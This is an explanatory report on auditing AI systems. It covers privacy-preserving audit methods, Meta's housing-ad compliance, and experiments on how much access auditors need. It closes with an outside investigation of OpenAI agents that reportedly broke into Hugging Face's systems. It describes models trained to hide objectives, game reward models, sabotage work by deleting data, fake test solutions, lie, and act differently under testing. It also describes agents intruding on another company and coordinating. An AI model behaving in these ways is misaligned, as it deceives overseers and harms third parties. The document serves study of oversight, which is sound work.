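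## Audits that keep data and models hidden from the auditor

Under the DSA, a platform with sensitive data can offer to let researchers analyse it on the platform's computers. Privacy-enhancing technologies go further by letting auditors get answers from data or a model they never see. Since 2023 the nonprofit OpenMined has tested such methods with Dailymotion, Anthropic and Google. Meta also used some of them to report on its housing advertisements under a settlement with the US Justice Department. These methods make secrecy a weaker excuse for refusing an audit. But in each case the company supplied the data or the model, and the auditor could do little to check that it was the right one.

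### Four ways to study hidden data

The simplest method is a remote query that the data holder approves. Suppose an auditor wants to know how repayment rates varied by postcode among the 200,000 old loans behind the loan-scoring model. The vendor sends her a table with the real columns but invented entries, and she uses it to write a short program that calculates the rates. The vendor's staff read the program, run it on the real records and send back only the results.

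This can still expose individual borrowers. An auditor could ask how many people in a village missed a payment, and then how many did apart from the mill owner. If the answers are 41 and 40, the auditor learns that the mill owner missed one. The vendor's staff could easily approve both questions without noticing what the answers reveal together.

Differential privacy guards against this by adding random noise to each figure, so the vendor might report 43 and 38. It limits how much any one person's record can affect the chance of any result:

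Pr(result | record included) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result | record left out)

The same limit applies with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy and more noise. For a simple count, the standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the count is off by two people on average, and no result is more than about 1.65 times as likely with the mill owner's record as without it.

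An error of two hardly matters in a count of 41,000, but it could hide a real difference among 20 people. Asking the same question repeatedly also averages out the noise, so the vendor has to limit the total number of answers. Ten answers at ε = 0.5 each add up to ε = 5, which raises the factor from 1.65 to 148.

A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. It is useful when both sides have something to hide, for example if the auditor has 1,000 secret test applications and the vendor has a secret model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

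1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signatures.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory.
3. The chip calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the software in the enclave, and signs it. This step is called attestation.
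4. The auditor and the vendor each compare the fingerprint with that of the program they agreed to run. If it matches, they send in the applications and the model through encrypted connections.
5. The program releases only the agreed result, such as the approval rates for men and women. The enclave then shuts down and destroys the key.

Changing a single line of the program would change the fingerprint. But a matching fingerprint reassures both sides only if they know what the program does, and each may want to hide some of its own code. Trask, Messing and colleagues suggest that hidden code should be allowed to use only approved functions that cannot send anything out of the enclave, such as adding two sets of numbers. The protection still fails if the chip's secrets leak, if the software has a security hole, or if the chip manufacturer and the cloud company conspire against the users.

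The fourth method, a zero-knowledge proof, shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls differ in colour, without telling him which is red. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, and shows them to her again, and she tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would guess correctly 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers he is convinced, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

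The loan vendor could publish a fingerprint of its secret weights and attach to each score a proof that those weights produced it. Applicants could check the proof without trusting a chip manufacturer. But proving a calculation usually takes far more work than doing it. The extra work is manageable for a scorecard with three inputs. A language model with a billion weights does roughly a billion multiplications for each token it writes, so the proof for a 500-token answer would have to cover about 500 billion multiplications.

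### Dailymotion, Anthropic and the UK government

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two of OpenMined's pilots. The Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand, sponsored the first in 2023. Outside researchers wanted to know whether the French video platform Dailymotion recommended suggestive videos more than others.

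Dailymotion uploaded each video's title, its tags and a measure of how strongly the algorithm recommended it to a secure server. The researchers wrote their code using mock data, and Dailymotion reviewed it and let it run on the real data. They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Because the researchers never saw the records, the two sides avoided a long legal review. The finding is useful, but Dailymotion approved the question and chose the data.

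OpenMined also worked with the AI research group EleutherAI on a demonstration in which outsiders queried a private set of training data. Queries like these could answer some questions that California's published summaries leave open, such as whether a developer removed dangerous material.

The second pilot that Beers and Toner describe was a 2024 rehearsal by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It used an enclave but no secret models or data. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five entries from a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code but not its questions. The institute could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide, but not its weights.

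Beers and Toner report that running the evaluation took under two hours. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues from OpenMined and its partners report that preparing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds of that time.

The participants complained that they had to handle too much technical detail, and wanted something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues also warn that larger models, which run on many chips, could leak secrets through the timing of messages between those chips.

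### Google's tests in 2026

The first tests with real secrets on both sides came in 2026, when Google DeepMind let two outside bodies test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. One was AVERI, an auditing research institute whose staff include *Frontier AI Auditing*'s lead author, Miles Brundage. It used unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The other was Singapore's AI safety institute, which used its own prompts to see whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore.

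Keeping the prompts secret guards against benchmark contamination, which inflates scores. Trask, Messing and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. Evaluators normally send their prompts through the developer's interface, where the developer can read them, and rely on its promise not to keep them. In the enclave, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

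*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum 2026), written for Google DeepMind, overstates what this pilot achieved when it says the method eliminates the need to compromise between the two sides' secrets. Some of the code that ran the model was Google's own, and the engineers could not rewrite it in time using only open-source parts, so AVERI had to accept code that nobody outside Google could fully inspect. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders could not rebuild Google's operating system to check its fingerprint. AVERI's protection from Google therefore depended partly on Google, though it was much better than sending the prompts in plain text.

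The technical report, most of whose authors work for Google or OpenMined, does not give the model's scores or the running time. It estimates that an enclave increases computing time by less than 5%, which would add less than half an hour to a ten-hour test. But this figure comes from a 2023 article by Nvidia, which makes the chip, not from the Gemini tests. Trask, Messing and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing.

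Model size could be another obstacle. The pilot used one Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would need at least 13 such chips just to hold it, and the enclave would have to protect the connections between them.

### Meta's housing advertisements

Some of these methods got a longer test under Meta's settlement with the Justice Department. In June 2022 the department sued the company, alleging that its system for delivering housing advertisements discriminated by race, sex and other traits. Advertisers chose who was eligible to see an advertisement, but Meta's algorithms decided which of those people saw it.

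The case was settled within a week. According to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid the maximum civil penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how the system measures unequal delivery:

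variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

The eligible share is the group's share of all the advertisements that eligible users saw in the past 30 days. The delivered share is the group's share of the impressions (the times an advertisement is shown) for one advertisement. If men's eligible share is 48% and women's is 52%, but men get 40% of the impressions and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (8% + 8%), or 8%. To reduce the gap, the system then changes how much it bids to show the advertisement to different people.

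Users tell Meta their sex, but Meta doesn't store their race. It estimates race from surnames and postcodes, a method that New York bars from its hiring audits. The method combines two statistics:

P(race | surname, area) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and one area is home to one in 10,000 of the country's white people and four in 10,000 of its Black people. Multiplying the surname and area figures for each group gives a white-to-Black ratio of 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 4, so someone with that surname who lives there has a 73% chance of being Black. Meta uses a threshold of 50%, so it would count all such people as Black and misclassify 27% of them.

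Errors like these can make delivery look fairer than it is. Suppose two groups each make up half of the eligible audience, but one gets only 40% of the impressions, a variance of 10%. If the estimates assign a random fifth of each group's impressions to the other group, the 40% will look like 44% (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60), and the variance will look like 6%.

Meta also adds noise to the totals for each race so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from them. When the noise pushes a small count below zero, Meta changes it to zero. The consultancy Guidehouse, which reviewed Meta's compliance, found that this could make advertisements with few impressions look more equal, but considered the practice reasonable.

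Meta and the Justice Department agreed on the share of housing advertisements that had to stay within a variance of 10% or 5%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for May to August 2024:

| Trait and maximum variance | Target, 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
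| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all eight targets, and Guidehouse's figures matched the company's exactly, as they had in Guidehouse's first review. But Guidehouse got its figures by applying the agreed formula to totals that Meta had already calculated. It had no records of individual users, so it tested Meta's method on synthetic data that it made itself. It also ran no test advertisements, so it had little way of checking whether the totals were correct.

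Meta also chose and paid Guidehouse, although the government had to approve the choice. Guidehouse probably had the right to ask for more information. The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that Meta had to provide any information needed to verify compliance, and that the court would settle disputes about this.

The targets had larger flaws. They counted impressions rather than the number of people who saw the advertisement. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, points out that an advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. Meta could also meet a target by showing an advertisement to fewer men without showing it to more women.

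Every advertisement also counts equally, however many people see it. If 92 advertisements with 2,000 impressions each stayed within the 10% limit for sex and eight with a million each exceeded it, Meta would meet its target of 91.7%. Only about 2% of the impressions would come from advertisements within the limit.

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by buying pairs of identical advertisements and running one of each pair with the system and the other without it. The system reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person. The researchers then tried splitting an advertiser's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost less. Guidehouse could not have discovered this from its data, which did not include costs.

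The court's oversight and the regular reviews were due to run until 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system or the outside reviewer since then. Researchers can still test how Meta delivers advertisements as Imana and colleagues did, using only the tools available to any advertiser.

### Choosing the question and checking the model

In OpenMined's deployments up to 2025, the company could refuse any question. Beers and Toner therefore want laws that make companies cooperate with important research and protect auditors from lawsuits and account suspensions. The DSA partly does this, since a regulator decides which data researchers may request. But even a willing company can answer only the questions that someone thinks to ask. Nathaniel Adams found the undisclosed function in New York's DNA software by reading the code, and an approved query would probably have missed it.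 An inspector who can read files and question staff on the company's premises is more likely to find something nobody expected.

It is also hard to confirm that customers are getting the audited model. An enclave can prove which model it ran, but the company could give customers a different one. One solution is to run the public service in an enclave as well, so that customers can compare its fingerprint with the one in the audit report. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that works in a similar way, with a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and its standing instructions. Zero-knowledge proofs could instead tie each answer to the audited weights.

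Either method would catch a vendor that secretly swapped its model for another, but changing even one weight also changes the fingerprint. A vendor that regularly retrained its model would need either a new audit each time or a rule about which changes are too small to require one. The fingerprint also wouldn't show whether loan officers overruled the scores.

False inputs are the hardest problem, because an enclave or a proof can show only that a calculation was correct for the data it was given. Dailymotion could have left out its most suggestive videos, and Meta could have sent Guidehouse wrong totals, although there is no evidence that either did. Beers and Toner point out that a company might delete a model's logs before an audit. Publishing a daily fingerprint of the logs would expose later deletions, but not events the company never recorded.

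Auditors can catch some false records by creating events of their own. Guidehouse could have bought a few hundred housing advertisements, as Imana and colleagues recommend for outside audits, and checked whether they appeared in Meta's data with the right number of impressions.

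## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

Google's enclave let auditors query a model without seeing its weights. Google had argued that queries were enough for a rigorous audit, but Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that they were not. Researchers have since tested this by planting flaws in AI models and counting how often auditors with different kinds of access find them. Queries were enough to measure unequal treatment and to find errors in small prediction models. Auditors had much more difficulty finding behaviour that researchers had trained a language model not to reveal, and access to the model's internals helped in some experiments but not in others.

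### The argument over black-box testing

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only query a chatbot can easily miss failures that only unusual wording sets off, because they can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts and have to guess which ones matter. They also can't test the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to give instructions for a weapon, they can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer, so they don't know whether the model would be safe without the filter. An auditor with the weights can test the model alone, or use gradients to search for prompts that make it fail. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on chosen examples, to find out whether it has harmful abilities that don't normally show.

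Google took the opposite view in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over the AI Act. It claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave testing of inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues make a more careful case for testing from outside. An auditor can't tell from training data whether a hiring model discriminates, because the same data can produce a fair model or an unfair one. Running the finished model shows how it behaves, whatever its developers intended. They compare this kind of testing to crash-testing a car and consider it "more than enough" in many cases. They accept that someone contesting a decision may also need to know how the developers built the system. They also suggest limiting the number of queries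 an auditor can make, because an auditor with enough queries could reconstruct the model.

The comparison with cars works well for harms that appear in ordinary use, such as unequal approval rates, but less well for rare failures. A crash laboratory knows which collisions are common and can reproduce them, but an auditor may not know which prompts make a chatbot fail.

### A model with a hidden objective

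In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used a game to study how much access an auditor needs, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit biases in its reward model, the program that grades its answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong with the model.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the team limited to queries did not find it, while access to the weights and training data allowed others to do so.

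This is suggestive but weak evidence. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the query-only team. The result also doesn't show whether the weights or the training data helped more, and a company might be willing to share only one of them.

Human teams can't play the same game twice, so Anthropic had AI agents play it repeatedly. According to its paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents often fixed on an early idea and stopped looking for others. Running many at once and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to their success. For example, one agent used the internals to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often,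 then confirmed it. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

### Larger contests in 2026

In a broader test, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

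With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The most useful extra tool raised the rate to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. With it, the agent could give the model raw text to continue, without the usual conversation format. A similar tool let the agent write the first few words of the model's reply and have the model finish it, and the success rate with that tool was 51.6%.

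Neither writing the start of a chatbot's replies nor bypassing the conversation format helped until the researchers added a second AI model to write many varied prompts, so most of the gain came from asking more and better questions. But a company would still have to cooperate, because the public version of its chatbot may not allow either technique.

Tools that used the model's internals were less successful. They helped with some of the easier models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against disclosure, the agent did three to four percentage points worse with these tools than with chat alone. One tool, which altered the model's internal values to make it more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false reports.

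These results seem to contradict those of the 2025 game, possibly because the auditors had different resources. None of the tools in the new test searched the training data, and the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that could not always use the evidence it was given. A better investigator might have followed up when one model's internals pointed to programming contests, but Haiku asked generic questions about puzzles and did not discover that the model was faking solutions to programming tests.

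How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered as much as the tools did. Success rates averaged 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. Nobody knows which group a real model with a hidden flaw would resemble.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models describe their own training. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained a small add-on that made each copy report its behaviour when asked. An agent using the add-on succeeded on 59% of attempts with the AuditBench models, compared with 44% for the best tool that read or altered the models' internals. But Sheshadri and colleagues had already reached 58.0% with queries, so the add-on's lead over black-box methods is small.

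On a replica of the model from the 2025 game, the add-on brought out 16 of 52 behaviours, compared with two without it. It never got the model to state the objective behind them, so an auditor would have found odd behaviours without learning why the model had them.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation for these mixed results. They trained 720 small language models to follow a hidden rule when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some models also learned to explain the rule truthfully, some learned to explain it falsely, and the rest were not trained to explain it. An AI auditor saw ten of each model's decisions and had to predict more of them.

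When the model's explanations were truthful, the auditor did at least as well by asking for them as by using any information about the model's internals. When the explanations were false or missing, gradients improved the auditor's predictions by three to five percentage points, while most other methods gave no reliable benefit. Access to internals therefore seems most valuable when the auditor can't trust the model's explanations, though even then the gain was modest.

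### Fine-tuning and human judgement

Fine-tuning may be a more promising use of deeper access. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small share of the trainable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour but shows it only in rare situations should learn it more easily than a model without it.

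The researchers first made five pairs of models. One model in each pair behaved badly, for example by leaving out clear risks, but only when its instructions suggested that nobody would review its answers. The researchers couldn't tell the two models apart using ten kinds of trick prompt, but the fine-tuning test distinguished them in all five pairs.

They then tried the test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that another team had found falsely claiming to have run code. That team had needed a large automated search to find prompts that triggered the behaviour. Fine-tuning only 5% of the trainable parameters brought out 64% as much of this behaviour as full training did. It brought out neither of two comparison behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

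An auditor using this method doesn't have to know what triggers a behaviour, but does have to suspect that the behaviour exists. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit. A company could let auditors use it without handing over the model's weights, since some developers already let customers fine-tune models through an online interface. This would address much of the trade-secret objection.

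A human auditor can also make a large difference. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a light version of the checks that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. The team trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations. From the results, a researcher correctly identified all five models within two hours.

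The agent on its own would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on single conversations, but it left the evidence out of its overall reports on the other two saboteurs. The human found that evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. More queries would not have helped the agent, because it had already collected the evidence it needed.

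The test was easier than a real outside audit in some ways. The researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and the human auditor was a co-author of the study who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits. An outsider would know less about how the company's models normally behave.

All of these contests except the test on Qwen use behaviour that researchers planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of methods for explaining language models, cautions that tools which find planted behaviour may not work as well on behaviour that arises naturally.

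### Small prediction models

Many systems that affect people's benefits or loans are much simpler than a chatbot, and outside testing works better on them. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to audit networks that predicted deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They had planted a relationship in some of the networks, such as a risk of death that rose only when two laboratory values were both high.

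GPT-6 Astra's success depended much more on being able to run calculations than on seeing the network's weights. When it could run calculations, it found the planted relationship in all 39 attempts, on networks with up to 38,401 weights, whether it could only query the network or could also see the weights. When it had the weights but couldn't run calculations, it succeeded every time on networks with 353 weights but only four times out of six on networks with 3,457.

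For *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), the same researchers then trained eight models on real data from a stroke trial to predict patients' outcomes. They made 24 flawed copies, reversing the effect of a known risk factor in some of them. Working only from queries, GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, which typically took 16 minutes each. The only flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversals.

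It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports the researchers could check, 60% failed a test they had set in advance. Most of these described something real but very small, while 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. GPT-6 Astra listed more problems on average for the sound models (17.3) than for the flawed ones (10.0). An agency given such a list would struggle to tell a flawed model from a sound one without checking each item.

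A simple program written by the researchers found all 24 flaws without any false reports. Comparing it with GPT-6 Astra is unfair, because the researchers knew which kinds of flaw to look for and used the same measures to judge the results. But GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, so the study doesn't show how well the model would find one that nobody had described.

Queries work well here partly because these models take only 25 well-defined inputs. An auditor can change one input at a time and measure the effect, as Lighthouse Reports did with Rotterdam's welfare model.

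### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues compared the value of different resources directly. Sarah Cen, one of the authors, had also co-written the argument that outside testing is often enough. They varied three things:

- access, from the output alone to the values in a network's internal layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output;
- data, meaning the number of queries the auditor can make;
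- computing power, which they measured by the size of the neural network the auditor uses to analyse the results.

They trained this second network, called a probe, at each combination of the three and recorded how well it did the audit.

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different gaps and let the auditor make between 4 and 100 queries. With reasonably large probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the models' internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Larger probes also helped, especially when there were many queries to analyse.

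The loan model in the first section approved 60% of men and 45% of women, a gap of 0.15. An error of 0.10 could make the gap look like 0.05, which a bank might dismiss, or 0.25, which would seem scandalous.

The result makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. If an auditor submits applications from 50 randomly chosen men and 50 randomly chosen women, the standard error of the gap (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 0.10. With 5,000 of each, it is about 0.01. For this kind of audit, a company that wants to protect its weights can reasonably offer the auditor more queries instead.

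The second task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion weights. In each conversation, a model had to judge whether a statement was true, and sometimes its instructions told it to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such instructions and gave a wrong answer to a question that it otherwise answered correctly.

The researchers measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. If three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest replies score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairings of a lie with an honest reply, so the AUROC is 8 ÷ 9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

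The average results were:

| Conversations available to the auditor | No internal layers | One internal layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

A hundred conversations with access to one internal layer were therefore slightly more useful than 3,000 with no internal access. Each further layer raised the score by 0.01 or less, so an auditor who can see the layer nearest the output has little reason to demand the rest for this task. More computing power also made little difference. With 3,000 conversations, a probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

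The scores behind these averages differ widely between models. With only the text of the replies, the score was 0.91 for Google's Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral's model. Full access raised the score for Mistral's model by 0.21. An access rule based on tests of Gemma would therefore give auditors of Mistral's model too little access.

Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 would give an auditor many false alarms if lies were rare. It might catch 90% of lies while wrongly flagging 5% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, then in 100,000 replies it would catch 90 of the 100 lies and also flag 4,995 honest replies. Someone would have to check more than 50 flagged replies, on average, to find each lie.

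The detectors also did much worse on new kinds of lies. With full access and 3,000 training conversations, the average score was 0.99 for the kind of lie in the training data but 0.67 for others, such as a model claiming not to know something when a user stated a harmful purpose. For one kind of lie, the scores for two of the models were no better than guessing. More training conversations often made results on new lies slightly worse, and more access did the same for some lies.

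The detectors had probably learned to recognise signs of the instruction to deceive as well as of lying. An auditor looking for deception in a real model wouldn't have thousands of labelled examples of the right kind, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.98 to how well such a detector could work.

In the remaining task, outputs alone could not reveal whether the answers that a developer reported were true.

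Goyal and colleagues hope auditors and companies can use such results to negotiate, so that a company that refuses one resource offers more of another. This seems realistic for fairness audits but less so for lie detection, where extra conversations did not fully replace internal access on average. The study did not test access to training data, documents or staff. Since searching the training data was one of the keys to winning the 2025 game, auditors should be careful about trading away that access based on these figures.

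### What a clean test result proves

Whatever access auditors have, they still have to decide how much a clean result is worth. Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 independent tests of a chatbot and sees no failures. As with the 60 sampled reports in a DSA audit, the auditor can find the failure rate, p, that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. But if people use the chatbot 10 million times a day, a 0.1% rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that there is less than one failure a day, the auditor would need about 30 million tests without a failure, equal to three days of real use.

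This might be good enough for harmless failures, such as a clumsy recipe, but it offers little assurance when a failure means usable instructions for a weapon.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the auditor wrote 100 prompts and reworded each one 30 times, all the versions of a prompt might pass or fail together. The 3,000 tests would then count as only about 100, and the limit would rise from 0.1% to about 3%. In the stroke study, Liu and Yang's three audits of each flawed model always agreed, so they based their margin of error on 24 results instead of 72.

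The tests must also resemble real use. Auditors usually choose prompts they expect to cause trouble, as Casper and colleagues would want. Passing 3,000 difficult tests may be more reassuring than passing 3,000 easy ones, but it doesn't show how often the system fails for ordinary users. Treutlein and colleagues warn that models that detect they are being tested may behave well during an audit even if they cause harm in real use.

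Auditors could make their tests more realistic by drawing prompts at random from the company's logs. These logs contain users' private conversations, so the company might run the tests on its own computers, as Amsterdam did for the reporters who studied its welfare model.

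## The outside investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 security incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during an internal test. Nobody had planted this behaviour for auditors to find. OpenAI let three people from two research organisations investigate, and they saw far more than most of the auditors described so far. But OpenAI set the dates they covered, agreed the questions with them in advance, and could remove non-public information from their report.

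### Seven questions and 18 days

Two of the investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The original plan was for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August to fill gaps in the data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in more detail than most of the published audits of New York's hiring software did.

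METR took no payment from OpenAI. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI used them only for testing;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what the agents did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned, and how their reasoning changed;
- whether they tried to conceal their actions;
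- whether they worked together;
- whether the design of the test contributed to their behaviour.

OpenAI asked for the question about the test's design to be included. The other six resemble questions that METR had proposed for investigations of this kind. The agreement left out three others that METR had proposed: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation and its planned remedies.

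The investigators could therefore describe what the agents did, but could say little about whether it would happen again. For example, one OpenAI researcher told them that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of what the investigators saw. They could not pursue this because the behaviour's origin in training was outside the scope of their investigation.

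OpenAI also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, explaining that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. This excluded related misbehaviour in training since May and a compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. Nearly all the data came from 7 July or later, so for the first 11 of the 18 days the investigators had little more than one transcript and OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

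### What the investigators could see

Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the incident, METR had described the access that a thorough investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal, which went well beyond what OpenAI later allowed:

| METR's proposal | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents, but not of the main model |
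| Complete transcripts of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days |

The investigators also received an archive of about 1.2 million entries, containing messages and pieces of files that the agents had sent each other. They had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems, so they had to request anything else they wanted. OpenAI met several of these requests.

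The main model, an internal research prototype, accounted for about 95% of the agents. After the incident OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it, and told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking up a model that has just attacked another company has an obvious security justification, but it kept the investigators from testing whether the model would behave the same way with different instructions, for example. Access to unreleased models is possible in principle. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on access to the most capable internal models of four developers, including OpenAI.

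OpenAI published its own report on the same day as the investigators, who had not seen it beforehand and whose scope did not include checking its claims. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report covers the period from before the attack to the days after it, but omits the specific prompt its researchers gave the agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings. Their validation is better than no check, but advisers who help a company with its own inquiry are less independent than investigators who publish their own report.

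### Evidence that OpenAI selected

For the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can easily miss agents that knew about the attack but took no part in it. For the third visit, OpenAI searched more broadly for every agent that had used the main message archive and found 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

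The investigators tested whether this larger set was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the archive and looked in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. If agents missing from the set had sent a fifth of the messages, about 20 of the 100 would have had no match. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their data had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages.

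Auditors could use this test whenever a company supplies two sets of records that should agree. It would not reveal anything omitted from both sets, and here OpenAI had supplied both. It would also have missed an agent that never posted a message. As a partial check, the investigators worked with an OpenAI researcher to examine the 18.8 million archive entries they had not received, and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication. They could also compare the timeline with an account that Hugging Face had published from its own records, which OpenAI could not select.

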